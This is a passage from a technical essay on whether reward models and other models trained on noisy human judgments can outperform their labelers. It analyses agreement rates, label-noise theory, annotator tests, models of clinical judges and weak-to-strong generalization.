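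The table also allows a rough test of how much averaging took place. A judge who always picked the output that most labelers prefer would match a randomly chosen labeler at least as often as two labelers match each other. For the screened group, that means at least 72.6% of the time, and probably a good deal more. The reward model falls short of that minimum by less than the margin of error with its own labelers and by 3 points with new ones. The comparison is loose because the rates may come from different sets of pairs, but it gives no sign that the model judges better than individual labelers.

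The labelers who skipped the screening test agreed with each other more than those who passed it, even though Ouyang and colleagues had hired the second group for its judgment. Perhaps the test selected people who notice more considerations and weigh them differently.

The gap between these rates and Anthropic's 63% doesn't cleanly measure labeler quality either. The 63% is agreement between crowdworkers and researchers, while InstructGPT's figures are agreement among labelers. The tasks also differed. OpenAI's labelers ranked four to nine responses at a time, and a ranking of nine yields 36 pairs, including the best response against the worst. Many of those pairs must be easier to judge than two responses from the same chatbot.

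Ouyang and colleagues asked labelers to prioritize helpfulness to the user during training, but truthfulness and harmlessness in the final evaluations, "since this is what we really care about". Even a reward model that predicted the training labels perfectly would still have differed from the researchers' real standard wherever the two priorities conflicted.

### Reward models, crowds and experts in later studies

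A full test of the claim would have a trained reward model, the labelers who trained it and independent experts all judge the same pairs. Some recent studies do part of this. *DualEval* (2026) compares two reward models with people's votes on 891 pairs of chatbot responses, excluding ties. On coding questions, a proprietary model picked the human winner 73.9% of the time and a publicly available one 57.3%. Over all the pairs, the rates work out to about 75% and 62%. This difference is much larger than the reward models' leads over labelers in the OpenAI and Anthropic studies, so whether a reward model matches a labeler depends heavily on the model. Because the comparison includes no experts, it can't show whether the model or the voter was wrong when they disagreed.

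*A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling* (2025) compares reward models with experts, but not with ordinary labelers. It uses RewardBench, a set of test pairs that each have an agreed better answer. The researchers sampled 50 items from those that their ten best reward models most often got wrong, and asked three senior doctoral students in language processing to judge them. The students' majority choice matched the benchmark's answer on 49 of the 50, so the disagreements almost always came from model errors rather than bad labels. The result doesn't show how reward models compare with people overall, because the researchers chose items that the models tended to get wrong.

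Machine translation has a longer history of comparing automatic scores, crowds and professionals. In *Experts, Errors, and Context*, Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2021) had professional translators mark every error in translations from ten sources, including human translators, for each of two language pairs. They then measured how closely other methods matched the professionals' ranking, using a correlation that runs from −1 (reverse order) to 1 (same order). For Chinese to English, crowdworkers' ratings from an annual translation competition correlated negatively with the professionals' ranking. Automatic metrics averaged 0.44 when ranking the machine systems.

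The metrics had not learned from the crowdworkers they outperformed. Even simple formulas that mostly count matching words or characters did better than the crowdworkers, averaging 0.34. The metrics were also poor at recognizing good human work. The average fell to 0.16 when the researchers added human translations to the ranking.

The crowd's errors in that study were partly systematic. Crowdworkers ranked one human translation from Chinese last of the nine they rated, while professionals ranked it second of ten. Freitag and colleagues think that crowdworkers favor literal translations, which are easier to check. A model trained on the crowdworkers' ratings would probably learn the same preference.

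Language models now often judge assistant dialogue by following a developer's written instructions, without any training on labelers' choices. If such a model outperforms crowdworkers, it has not surpassed the people who trained it, because the crowdworkers' choices were not part of its training. The result does show what a language model's earlier training might contribute if someone turned it into a reward model.

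In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026) compared 13 language models with 165 crowdworkers and with themselves, three doctoral students in political science. All of them followed the same written rules to classify texts from 14 published studies, for instance by whether a text was about taxes. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the level expected by chance. Alpha is stricter than an agreement rate when one answer is rare. In one task, for example, the students agreed 90% of the time, but their alpha was only 0.37.

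On the seven tasks where the students agreed most, their average alpha with one another was 0.61. Every language model except the oldest had an alpha with the students of between 0.47 and 0.64. On the other seven tasks, the students' alpha with one another was 0.28, and the same models had alphas with them of between 0.29 and 0.44. Crowdworkers agreed with the students less than the language models did on both sets of tasks.

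The comparison has some weaknesses. The researchers drafted the rules with help from one of the 13 models, so the wording may suit language models. Crowdworkers classified only 20 texts per study, half of them chosen because the language models disagreed about them. The students are also not quite experts because they skipped the usual training and discussion, and Nakamura and colleagues warn that a trained team would probably agree more. In a check on some of the tasks, however, the students did not disagree noticeably more with subject specialists or the original studies' annotators than with one another.

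On the tasks with higher agreement, the language models matched the third student's label about 89% of the time when the other two students agreed, but only 66% when they disagreed. Crowdworkers also disagreed more on the texts that divided the students. Nakamura and colleagues infer that much of the disagreement comes from unclear texts or unclear rules, not from careless judges. To test this, they rewrote the rules for one task, which asked whether a text discusses an adversary's domestic politics. The students' alpha rose from about 0.27 to 0.64, and most of the newer language models also came closer to the students' labels. Anthropic had deliberately left "helpful" and "harmless" for its crowdworkers to interpret, so clearer definitions might have raised the 63% agreement in its study even with the same labelers.

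## What agreement rates can and cannot show

A model can agree with human labelers more often than they agree with each other, so inter-annotator agreement is not the upper limit on a model's score that many machine-learning researchers take it to be. In the summarization study, the 6.7B reward model matched a labeler's choice 70.8% of the time, while another labeler did so only 68.6% of the time. Simple arithmetic shows how this can happen. The same arithmetic can turn agreement rates into estimates of accuracy, but only under assumptions that the summarization figures contradict.

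### Agreement between labelers is not a ceiling

Suppose that one summary in every pair is better, and that each labeler picks it with probability p, independently of the other labelers. Two labelers agree when both are right or both are wrong:

agreement = p² + (1 − p)²

If each labeler is right 80% of the time, two labelers agree with each other 68% of the time. A perfect judge agrees with a labeler 80% of the time, whenever the labeler is right. Two labelers agree less often because both make mistakes, usually on different pairs of responses.

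The observed 68.6% implies that p is about 80.5%. A perfect judge would have matched a labeler about 80.5% of the time, so the reward model's 70.8% is well within what is possible.

Richie, Grover and Tsui (2022) demonstrated the point with a simulation in *Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance*. Two simulated annotators labeled each item yes or no at random, with odds that depended on the item. The researchers trained a simple classifier on 1,000 of these labels, half from each annotator, and tested it on 100 items that both had labeled. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Over 100 runs, kappa averaged 0.16 between the two annotators and about 0.35 between the classifier and the annotators.

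The classifier did better because it was consistent. If each annotator labels an item "yes" 70% of the time, two annotators agree on it 58% of the time, but a model that always labels it "yes" agrees with either of them 70% of the time. The classifier kept its lead under many other conditions, but could lose it when the annotators relied heavily on information that the researchers had hidden from the classifier.

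Richie and colleagues describe a 2015 project that collected new word-similarity ratings because models had already reached the annotators' agreement rate on the older sets. This rate was mistaken for a ceiling, and the older ratings could probably still have distinguished better models from worse ones.

But the simulated items had no correct answers, only answers that the annotators tended to give, so agreeing with the annotators more than they agreed with each other did not make the classifier correct. If a reward model predicts labelers' choices better than the labelers predict each other's, that may likewise show only that it follows their common preferences more consistently than any one of them does.

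### Estimating accuracy from the summarization figures

When two judges have different accuracies, p and q, they agree at the rate pq + (1 − p)(1 − q). This is easier to use in another form. Call 2p − 1 a judge's skill, which is 0 for someone who guesses and 1 for someone who is always right. Then:

2 × agreement − 1 = one judge's skill × the other judge's skill

For two labelers, the left side is 0.372, so a labeler's skill is the square root of that, 0.61, which corresponds to the same 80.5% accuracy as before. For a labeler and the 6.7B model, the left side is 0.416. Dividing by 0.61 gives the model a skill of 0.68, or an accuracy of about 84%. By this estimate, the model is 3.6 percentage points more accurate than the labelers who trained it.

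Estimates of the model's accuracy are lower when they are based on its agreement with other judges. Each row below keeps the labelers' accuracy at 80.5% and estimates the model's accuracy from a different agreement rate. The last row treats every labeler ensemble as a vote of three labelers.

| Agreement rate used | Observed rate | Implied accuracy of the 6.7B model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Model with a labeler | 70.8% | 84.1% |
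| Model with researchers | 78.0% | 80.8% |
| Model with the ensemble | 72.5% | 78.1% |

The model judges better than a labeler in the top row, about as well in the middle row and worse in the bottom row. If all the assumptions held and the samples were large, the three estimates would be the same.

The three agreement rates among labeler, model and researcher are also enough to solve for each one's accuracy, without using the labelers' agreement with each other. This gives 82.1% for a labeler, 82.4% for the model and 93.2% for a researcher. The model's advantage nearly disappears because its skill relative to a labeler's now depends only on how often each matched the researchers, and those two rates are almost equal.

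Sampling error could explain why these estimates differ. If the errors in the rates are independent, the 3.6-point advantage has a standard error of about 4.2 points. The directly measured lead of 0.3 points is about as uncertain, with a 95% interval from roughly 8 points behind the labelers to 9 points ahead.

Settling the matter would take much more data. The model and a labeler disagreed on about 29% of pairs, and only those pairs can show a difference between them. If both judged the same pairs, researchers would have to label about 130,000 of them, twice the size of the whole released dataset, to put a 0.3-point lead two standard errors above zero. A 5-point lead would need only about 470 pairs, so a modest study could have detected a large advantage.

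*Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers* (Xu, Walder and Xu, 2021) derives a more cautious test that also needs no answer key. Two labelers who are both right must agree, so their agreement rate is at least the chance that both are right. If one labeler being right does not make another less likely to be right, that chance is at least p², where p is a labeler's average accuracy. So p is at most the square root of the agreement rate. For the summarization labelers, that limit is 82.8%.

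Xu and colleagues then treat the model's agreement with a set of reference labels as its minimum accuracy. This works if the model is right more often than wrong on the items where the reference is wrong. The 6.7B model's minimum is 72.5% with the ensemble's labels as the reference and 78.0% with the researchers' labels. Both are below 82.8%, so the test does not show that the model is more accurate than an average labeler. The test can show this for some models. On a task of judging whether one sentence follows from another, with 10,000 items and five annotators per item, Xu and colleagues put the annotators' maximum accuracy at about 90% and the best model's minimum at 92%.

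### Where the assumptions fail

The researchers' agreement with one another is the clearest sign that the simple formula does not fit. If labelers are 80.5% accurate and match researchers 77.7% of the time, the formula implies that researchers are about 95% accurate and should agree with one another about 91% of the time. The three-rate solution predicts 87%, but the researchers actually agreed 73% ± 4% of the time.

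One questionable assumption is that all pairs are equally difficult. When difficulty varies, the formula can overestimate the labelers' accuracy and underestimate an excellent model's. Suppose labelers are 95% accurate on half the pairs and 60% accurate on the rest. Their average accuracy is 77.5%, but they agree with each other about 71% of the time, which the formula converts to an accuracy of nearly 83%. It would also estimate a perfect judge's accuracy at only 92%.

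The formula also assumes that every pair has one correct answer. In some pairs, the two summaries are about equally good, so which one a person chooses is weak evidence of their accuracy. Stiennon and colleagues attribute much of the disagreement to difficult, subjective comparisons. Researchers agreed on only about 65% of the hardest comparisons and about 80% of the easiest.

The rates may also describe different pairs. Judging by the standard errors, the labeler–researcher rate rests on the equivalent of about 390 independent comparisons, the model–researcher rate on about 110, and the researcher–researcher rate on about 120. The first number may be larger because several labelers judged each pair that a researcher judged, or because the sets of pairs differ. Leaving out pairs on which a judge was indifferent would also remove different pairs from each rate.

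Labelers agreed with researchers more often than either group agreed internally. Given the rates within the two groups, the formula predicts that a labeler and a researcher will agree 70.7% of the time, 7 points below the observed rate. If the groups are large and judge the same pairs, varying difficulty and shared mistakes can't explain this gap, because they raise agreement within the groups at least as much as agreement between them. The most likely explanations are therefore differences in the pairs judged, the small number of researchers, or chance, since the gap is only a little over two standard errors.

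### Errors the model learned from its labelers

The assumption that matters most for reward models is that judges make their mistakes independently. A reward model learns from labelers' choices, so it may well make the mistakes they tend to make. Suppose that c measures how far two judges tend to be right on the same pairs (technically, it is the covariance between their being right). Their agreement rate is then:

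pq + (1 − p)(1 − q) + 2c

Positive values of c raise agreement without making either judge more accurate, so anyone who leaves out the last term will overestimate the judges' accuracy.

An extreme case comes from the summarization study, where Stiennon and colleagues tested not only reward models but also a rule that picks whichever summary an ordinary summarization model gives the higher probability. The rule made the same choice with the 1.3B model as with the 6.7B model 92.7% ± 1.2% of the time. The simple formula would put the accuracy of both versions at about 96%. But they agreed with researchers only about 62% and 63% of the time, not much better than guessing, and they mostly made the same mistakes.

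The two reward models also agree with each other more often than the formula predicts. Their agreement with labelers implies accuracies of about 76% and 84%, so they should make the same choice about 68% of the time. They agreed 78.8% ± 1.8% of the time, and the excess is about as large on the 6.7B summarizer's output. Some of the excess may arise because some comparisons are easier than others, or because the models had similar training before training on labels. The models also learned from the same labelers, so some of the mistakes they share are probably the labelers' mistakes too.

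Varying the number of traps, the pairs on which most labelers choose wrongly, shows how badly such mistakes can distort the estimates. Suppose again that labelers split 80 to 20 on all 100 pairs and the reward model always picks the popular answer.

| Traps among the 100 pairs | Labeler's true accuracy | Model's true accuracy | Agreement between labelers | Agreement of model with labeler |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
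| 0 | 80% | 100% | 68% | 80% |
| 20 | 68% | 80% | 68% | 80% |
| 60 | 44% | 40% | 68% | 80% |

The agreement rates are the same in every row, so the formula always gives the labelers 80% and the model 100%, even in the last row, where the model is worse than its labelers. The test by Xu and colleagues would also fail in that row if the reference were the majority choice of a large ensemble. The model would match that reference perfectly, so it would be wrong whenever the reference was wrong, which breaks the condition for treating agreement as a minimum.

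Adding researchers does not necessarily fix the estimates. Suppose there are 20 traps and the researchers are always right. They agree with the model 80% of the time and with a labeler 68% of the time, so these rates are the true accuracies. But solving for accuracy from the three agreement rates gives 100% for the model and only 80% for the researchers, because the calculation counts the preferences that the model and labelers share as correct. In this example, comparing directly with the researchers is much more trustworthy.

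The direct comparison also fails if researchers make the same mistakes as labelers. In the example, researchers who always chose the popular answer would match the model on all 100 pairs and a labeler on 80. The model's lead would appear to be 20 points when it is really 12. Shared mistakes raise the model's score more than a labeler's because the model follows the shared preference more consistently than a single labeler does.

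### One person, a majority and the alternative annotator test

A reward model can beat a single labeler just by being more consistent, but the majority choice of many labelers is nearly as consistent as the model. To beat the majority of a large group, the model must be right on pairs where most labelers are wrong. The majority of three labelers is a standard between these two. If the summarization labelers erred independently at the estimated rate, the majority of three would be right 90% of the time and match researchers about 86% of the time. Ensembles actually matched researchers 84.4% of the time, so voting seems to have removed many of the labelers' random errors.

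*The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) presents a more systematic way to compare a model with individual people. The test is designed for researchers who need to justify replacing human annotators with a language model. It requires at least three annotators and usually 50 to 100 items.

The test leaves out one annotator at a time. For each item, it compares how well the model and that person each agree with the remaining annotators. Suppose Ana, Ben and the model choose summary A, and Carla chooses summary B. When Carla is left out, the model matches both remaining people and she matches neither, so the model wins the item. When Ana is left out, she and the model both match Ben but not Carla, so they tie.

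A statistical test then checks whether the model does about as well as the omitted person, or better, across all items, with a correction for multiple comparisons. The model passes if it succeeds against at least half of the annotators.

"About as well" includes an allowance for the lower cost of using a model, which Calderon and colleagues suggest setting at 0.1 for crowdworkers, 0.15 for trained workers and 0.2 for experts. The allowance makes sense when deciding whether to hire more people, but it lets a model pass while being worse than the people it replaces. For claims that a model outperforms people, they recommend an answer key and no allowance. They also warn against relying on averages. A model that scores 70 on an exam beats the average of three people who score 80, 80 and 20, but it beats only one of them.

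The version of the test for cases with only one expert fits the summarization study better. It compares how often the model and each non-expert match the expert. Researchers could serve as the expert and labelers as the non-experts. The allowance would matter a lot for the smaller reward model, which matched researchers 5.5 percentage points less often than labelers did. With enough data, it could pass under the 0.15 allowance for trained workers. Without an allowance, the 6.7B model's result would depend on how it compared with each labeler, but the published table pools the labelers.

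The standard version of the test can't show that a model corrects its labelers' shared mistakes. Calderon and colleagues prove that a judge who always gives the annotators' majority choice gets the best possible score, even though that judge repeats every mistake the majority makes. On a question that most annotators get wrong, a judge who answers correctly would score lower than most of the annotators who made the mistake.

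A judge with little discernment can also do well by matching common answers. In one set of expert ratings of summaries, 89% of the scores for factual consistency were 5 out of 5. Mistral, a small language model, also gave mostly 5s, and it was the only one of six models to pass on consistency. Across all the qualities the experts rated, its scores correlated with theirs at just 0.12. Calderon and colleagues suggest correcting for this by giving more weight to items with rarer labels.

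Their test requires the same annotators to label the same set of items, which is uncommon in preference data. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) removes that requirement. For each item, it repeatedly draws three human labels, replaces one with the model's label, and checks whether agreement among the three labels falls by more than a small allowed margin. On MultiPref, a collection of human preferences between AI responses, substituting labels from Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro raised average agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, from 0.28 to 0.33.

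A rise like this means that the model reflects the annotators' common judgment better than a typical annotator does. On a set of photographs with an answer key, models that passed the test also tended to be accurate. Omar and colleagues tried 45 combinations of model and prompting method. Eight of the nine that were at least as accurate as the average annotator passed, and none of the other 36 did. But these photographs, of things like cats and trucks, were a favorable case because annotators labeled 94% of them correctly and so had few mistakes to share. Omar and colleagues acknowledge that their test cannot detect errors that a model shares with the annotators.

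### No model trained on researcher labels

The performance gap recovered would compare the reward model's lead over the labelers with the lead of a copy trained on correct labels. Stiennon and colleagues trained their reward models only on labelers' choices, so the figure cannot be computed.

The study's other figures are poor substitutes for the missing one because none is an estimate of how well a 6.7B model could learn from researcher labels. With the ensemble's 84.4% as the upper limit, the reward model would have recovered about 4% of the gap, and with 100%, about 1%. The researchers' 73% agreement among themselves is lower than the labelers' starting point, so using it as the limit would give a negative result.

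Even knowing the upper limit would not help much with so few test pairs. If the limit were 85%, the 0.3-point lead would again be about 4% of the gap, with a standard error of around 60 percentage points.

The comparison model would also need as many labels as the original, far more than the researchers could have supplied. A copy trained on 8,000 researcher labels would have about an eighth as much data. Based on the study's trend, that alone would lower its accuracy by around 3.3 points, which could hide much of the benefit of better labels. A fairer design would train a second copy on 8,000 labeler choices for the same pairs and test both copies on new pairs judged by researchers.

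## Why a model can be more accurate than its labels

The agreement figures are too uncertain to show whether the early reward models judged better than their labelers. In theory, if labeling mistakes are random, a model trained on enough labels can make far fewer mistakes than the labels contain. It is less clear how much this depends on what the model knew before it saw any labels.

### Random flips shrink a preference without reversing it

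Suppose careful labelers would prefer summary A to summary B with probability p, and haste then flips each choice with probability η (the Greek letter eta), whichever summary it favored. A label ends up favoring A if the labeler preferred A and no flip occurred, or preferred B and a flip did occur:

observed preference = p(1 − η) + (1 − p)η = η + (1 − 2η)p

Subtracting one half from both sides shows what the flips do to the margin:

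observed preference − ½ = (1 − 2η)(p − ½)

As long as the label error rate η is below 50%, the observed preference stays on the same side of 50% as the true one. With η at 0.2, a true preference of 70% for A becomes 62%, and one of 90% becomes 74%. A model that learns the observed preferences accurately will still score A above B, so it picks A every time.

Random label errors shrink the margin the model has to detect. If a fraction η = 0.2 of labels are flipped, a 20-point lead over chance falls to 12 points. Because sampling error falls with the square root of the number of labels, the number needed to detect the lead grows roughly as 1/(1 − 2η)². That is 2.8 times as many labels at η = 0.2, 25 times at 0.4 and 100 times at 0.45. For example, it takes about 25 labels to put a 70% preference two standard errors above one half, and about 70 labels for a 62% preference.

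If the summarization study's labelers were about 80% accurate, as the simple agreement formula suggests, then η was about 0.2. By this rule of thumb, the study's 64,832 comparisons would be worth about 23,000 error-free ones.

Flips also shrink the gaps between scores. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a 90% preference corresponds to a score gap of 2.2, but the observed 74% gives a gap of only 1.05. Even an overwhelming preference can't appear stronger than 80%. The model's scores therefore understate how clear a choice is, but they still rank the options correctly.

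Angluin and Laird (1988), in *Learning From Noisy Examples*, proved a general result of this kind for yes-or-no rules. Kearns (1998), in *Efficient Noise-Tolerant Learning From Statistical Queries*, credits them with the first study of such noise in learning theory. Their example is a customs official who learns to recognize smugglers from past searches, some of which missed a stash or caught an innocent traveler carrying someone else's contraband. A rule that is wrong about a fraction d of travelers disagrees with the noisy records at this rate:

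η + (1 − 2η)d

The correct rule has a d of 0, so it disagrees with the records least often. Any rule with an error rate of at least ε disagrees more often by at least ε(1 − 2η). Given enough records, the official can choose the rule with the fewest disagreements, without knowing which records are wrong. The number of records needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of candidate rules, so considering many more rules requires few additional records. The proof assumes that the correct rule is among the candidates, and Angluin and Laird show that finding the rule with the fewest disagreements can be computationally intractable.

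Labeling errors do much less harm when they are random. Angluin and Laird cite work by Kearns and Li on the case where an adversary chooses and labels a share of the examples. If that share is 20%, then for a wide class of rules no method can guarantee an error rate of 20% or less, however much data it has. Random flips at the same rate only multiply the amount of data needed by 2.8.

Labeling errors that mostly favor one answer can teach a model the wrong ranking, even if nobody corrupts the labels on purpose. Suppose 60% of careful labelers would prefer a plain, accurate summary to a smoother rival, but haste makes 30% of them choose the rival instead and causes no errors in the other direction. The accurate summary then gets only 0.6 × 0.7, or 42%, of the choices. A model trained on these labels learns to rank the rival higher, although only 18% of all choices flipped.

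*Learning Guarantee of Reward Modeling Using Deep Neural Networks* (Luo, Ge and colleagues, 2025) shows how much clear preferences help a reward model. It bounds the model's regret, which is the quality lost by choosing the output with the highest estimated score instead of the best one. With no assumption about how clear the preferences are, the bound shrinks with the cube root of the squared error in the scores, so dividing the squared error by 1,000 divides the bound by 10. If very few preferences are close to 50/50, the bound shrinks almost in proportion to the squared error, so the same improvement divides it by almost 1,000.

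### Pooling labels across similar pairs

When each pair of outputs has only one label, a majority vote isn't possible. A reward model still combines labels across pairs, because it scores every output with the same weights. Training on one pair shifts those weights slightly, which also changes the scores of similar outputs.

In the earlier example of 1,000 pairs, one summary in each pair invents a fact, and 70% of the labels mark the accurate one as better. If the network already has an internal feature that detects invented facts, training only has to set the size of the penalty for them. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the penalty settles near the logarithm of 0.7/0.3, or 0.85, with a standard error of about 0.07. Any one label has a 30% chance of being wrong, but the penalty is about 12 standard errors from zero. With only 10 such pairs, at least half the labels would be wrong about 15%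 of the time.

The network can pool labels only across pairs it recognizes as similar. If it can't distinguish invented facts from real ones, 1,000 labels based on that difference will have no pattern it can detect, and it will learn little from them.

Training repeatedly on the same pairs can undo some of the benefit. On the first pass, the network scores each pair before being trained on that pair's label, so it improves mainly by learning patterns that hold across pairs. On later passes, it can also reduce its loss by memorizing individual labels. A mistaken label is easy to memorize because no second label on the same pair contradicts it. Stopping after one pass limits memorization but doesn't rule it out.

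When Ouyang and colleagues trained the InstructGPT reward model on all the pairs shuffled together, it overfitted within a single pass, meaning that it fitted its training labels at the expense of accuracy on new pairs. Each response in a ranking of nine appears in eight pairs, so the model trained on the same responses repeatedly. The researchers fixed this by processing all the pairs from one ranking together.

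### Models of human judges

Psychologists found decades ago that a simple model of a person's judgments can be more accurate than the person. Goldberg (1970), in *Man Versus Model of Man*, reanalyzed the judgments of 29 clinical psychologists who had used 861 patients' scores on the 11 scales of a personality test to judge whether each patient was psychotic or neurotic. For each psychologist, Goldberg fitted a weighted sum of the 11 scores to predict that psychologist's ratings, without using the patients' actual diagnoses.

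Goldberg then correlated the psychologists' and the models' ratings with the diagnoses, where 1 is perfect and 0 is useless. The typical psychologist scored 0.28 and the typical model 0.31. The gain was small but consistent, with 86% of the models more accurate than the psychologist they imitated. Even when Goldberg built each model from a tenth of the cases and compared it with the psychologist on the rest, the model was more accurate 72% of the time. He attributed this to human inconsistency. A tired or distracted clinician may rate the same profile differently on different days, while a formula always gives it the same rating.

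Averaging all 29 psychologists' ratings worked better still, at 0.35, while a model of that average scored 0.33. The order was the same in the summarization study, where the labeler ensemble did better than the reward model, and the reward model did as well as a single labeler or slightly better.

A formula in Goldberg's paper shows why modeling helps individuals but not the group. Modeling a judge increases accuracy by removing inconsistency and reduces accuracy by dropping any valid judgment that a weighted sum can't express. For the typical psychologist, the gain was about 0.072 and the loss 0.046. Averaging 29 people had already removed much of the inconsistency, so the group's gain was only about 0.036, while its loss was 0.052.

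Goldberg also quotes Cronbach and Gleser's 1965 warning that if judges share misconceptions about what the information means, a model of those judges will use a flawed strategy too.

Later studies mostly agree that models of judges are more accurate than the judges. In a meta-analysis presented by Kaufmann (2016), the models were more accurate in 42 of 52 tasks. But Dawes, in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979), questioned whether the models succeed by recovering the judge's own policy. He and a colleague compared models of judges with weighted sums that used random weights, fixing only whether each weight was positive or negative. The table gives average correlations with the true outcomes.

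| What the judges estimated | Judges | Models of the judges | Random weights | Equal weights |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Psychosis or neurosis | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 |
| Students' grades (judges from Illinois) | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| Students' grades (judges from Oregon) | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| Later faculty ratings of students | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 |
| Values assigned to ellipses by a formula | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.97 |

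Random weights did about as well as the models of the judges, and equal weights did better. Much of the advantage must therefore come from adding up relevant scores consistently, whatever the exact weights. Similarly, a reward model might beat its labelers partly because of the features it brings to the task, not only because it removes noise from their preferences.

### Imitators that beat the experts they learned from

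Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, found a similar effect in networks that learned to play chess by predicting the next move in online games. Three networks trained only on games by players rated up to 1000, 1300 and 1500, respectively, without being given the rules or the players' ratings. The 1000 and 1300 networks both reached ratings of around 1500 against the chess engine Stockfish.

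They did so only at a low temperature, a setting that controls how a network chooses among the moves it predicts. At a temperature of 1, it plays each move as often as it predicts a player would. Zhang and colleagues prove that a perfect imitator of this kind can't beat the best of its experts if every expert is equally likely to have supplied each example, because its average result is the average of theirs. At a temperature near zero, the network almost always plays the most probable move, which is like taking a vote among the players. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.001 raised the 1000 network's rate of matching Stockfish's first choice from 22.6% to 29.6%. Its chance of winning rose by about 2 percentage points on average and by more than 5 in some positions, so much of the improvement probably came from avoiding occasional blunders.

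When a reward model picks the output with the higher score, it works like a network sampled at temperature zero, and consistency makes it more accurate in the same way.

Most chess positions after the opening are unique, so these networks also had to pool moves across similar positions. In a simpler test, Zhang and colleagues simulated five experts who each used a slightly wrong version of the correct rule. Much as in reward modeling, each of the 10,000 examples got only one label, from an expert chosen at random. A linear model trained on these labels beat the best expert when the experts' errors were diverse enough and the temperature was low.

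The chess network trained on games by players rated up to 1500 did not surpass those players. Zhang and colleagues suggest that this is because random mistakes explain the difference between players rated 1000 and 1500, but not the difference between players rated 1500 and 2000. Moves in common positions did vary less in the sets of games with higher rating limits. The researchers add that denoising is not evidence that a model can find solutions beyond those of human experts.

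*A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang et al., 2025) distinguishes three ways a model can outperform the sources it imitates. In skill denoising, the sources' independent mistakes cancel out. In skill selection, the model follows the sources that know the subject. In skill generalization, it combines what different sources know to answer a question that none of them could.

They tested all three with simulated experts who wrote paragraphs about fictional people and places, so a language model could not have learned the facts beforehand. For denoising, each expert knew a random share of the facts and had a false belief about every other fact. After training on 10 million paragraphs by 100 experts who each knew only 20% of the facts, GPT-2 answered more than 80% of questions correctly. But at a temperature of 1, its accuracy stayed close to that of the experts.

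This result does not carry over directly to reward models. About 20 of the 100 experts answered any given question correctly, while the other 80 split their votes among many wrong answers, so the right answer usually got the most votes. A choice between two summaries has only one wrong answer, so denoising can improve on labelers only where they are right more than half the time.

Skill selection can work even when most people are wrong about a subject, if those people rarely write about it. Abreu and colleagues simulated experts who each knew particular areas and wrote mainly about them. With enough experts, the model became almost perfectly accurate, even when each expert knew only 1% of the facts. Reward models could benefit in the same way if labelers mostly judge subjects they know. This condition is plausible for Anthropic's crowdworkers, who chose their own topics, but less so for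 OpenAI's summarization labelers, who compared summaries of other people's Reddit posts.

Skill generalization was much harder. The researchers asked questions that required two facts from different areas, such as where a song's composer was born. One expert knew the composer and another knew the birthplace. A one-billion-parameter Llama model answered 34% correctly, compared with 20% for simple guessing strategies. Letting it write out the intermediate step raised this to over 60%, but the researchers note that this turns the task into skill selection.

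### Mistakes with correctly labeled neighbors

A model can sometimes correct systematic mistakes in its labels. In *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan (2024) trained a classifier on movie reviews labeled by a crude rule. The rule marks a review as positive if it contains "incredible" more often than "horrible", and as negative if the reverse is true. It always gives the same review the same label, so labeling the reviews again would not correct its mistakes.

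A rule that labels film reviews by words like "incredible" and "horrible" might wrongly mark "an incredible waste of time" as positive but correctly mark "a horrible waste of time" as negative. A classifier that treats paraphrases alike can't match both labels, and if most similar reviews are labeled correctly, it will tend to call both negative. Lang and colleagues prove that a model can correct errors in its training labels this way when it can't reproduce them without also getting many similar, correctly labeled examples wrong.

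Lang and colleagues' student was a simple classifier built on SentenceBERT, a pretrained network that places texts with similar meanings close together. Among negative reviews that the rule had labeled, the rule was wrong 11% of the time and the student only 4%. Among positive ones, the rule was wrong 33% of the time and the student 35%. They also measured how well the wrongly and correctly labeled reviews connected through paraphrases, and found a much stronger connection for negative reviews (0.85, against 0.50 for positive ones). Their theory correctly predicted that the student would improve on the rule only for negative reviews.

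Whether a student model becomes more accurate than its labels can depend on its features. Lang and colleagues point out that a classifier that only counts words could fit the labels perfectly by putting all its weight on "incredible" and "horrible". It would then repeat every mistake in the labels.

Whether a mistake averages out depends on the model as well as the labeler. Even if a labeler makes the same mistake every time on a certain kind of pair, the model can correct it by grouping those pairs with others that are labeled correctly. But if most labels in the group share the mistake, the model learns it, as may happen with the dead links in Anthropic's study.

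Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, relate a student's improvement to how far it departs from its labels, which they call misfit. Their main theorem covers the prediction of numbers, with errors measured as average squared differences:

student's true error ≤ weak supervisor's true error − misfit

If the supervisor's error is 0.30 and the misfit is 0.10, the student's error is at most 0.20. The proof is geometric. Training picks the function nearest to the supervisor's labels among those the student can represent. If the correct function is among them and the set is convex (any blend of two members is also a member), the supervisor, the student and the correct function form a triangle with an angle of at least 90° at the student. By the Pythagorean theorem, the squared distance from supervisor to correct function (the supervisor's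 error) is at least the squared distance from supervisor to student (the misfit) plus the squared distance from student to correct function (the student's error).

In the simulations, the gain was nearly equal to the misfit. On real data about how readily molecules dissolve in fat, the students' errors were 0.04 to 0.17 above the bound, probably because the students could not represent the correct function exactly and learned from limited samples.

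Disagreeing with its labels doesn't by itself make a model more accurate, however. When Charikar and colleagues had a model with good features supervise one with poor features, the misfit between the student and its supervisor measured how much accuracy the student lost. A reward model that disagrees with its labelers on 30% of pairs may be correcting their mistakes or failing to learn their correct judgments. The theorem also doesn't cover choices between two outputs, so it applies to reward models only by analogy.

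### Averaging or earlier knowledge

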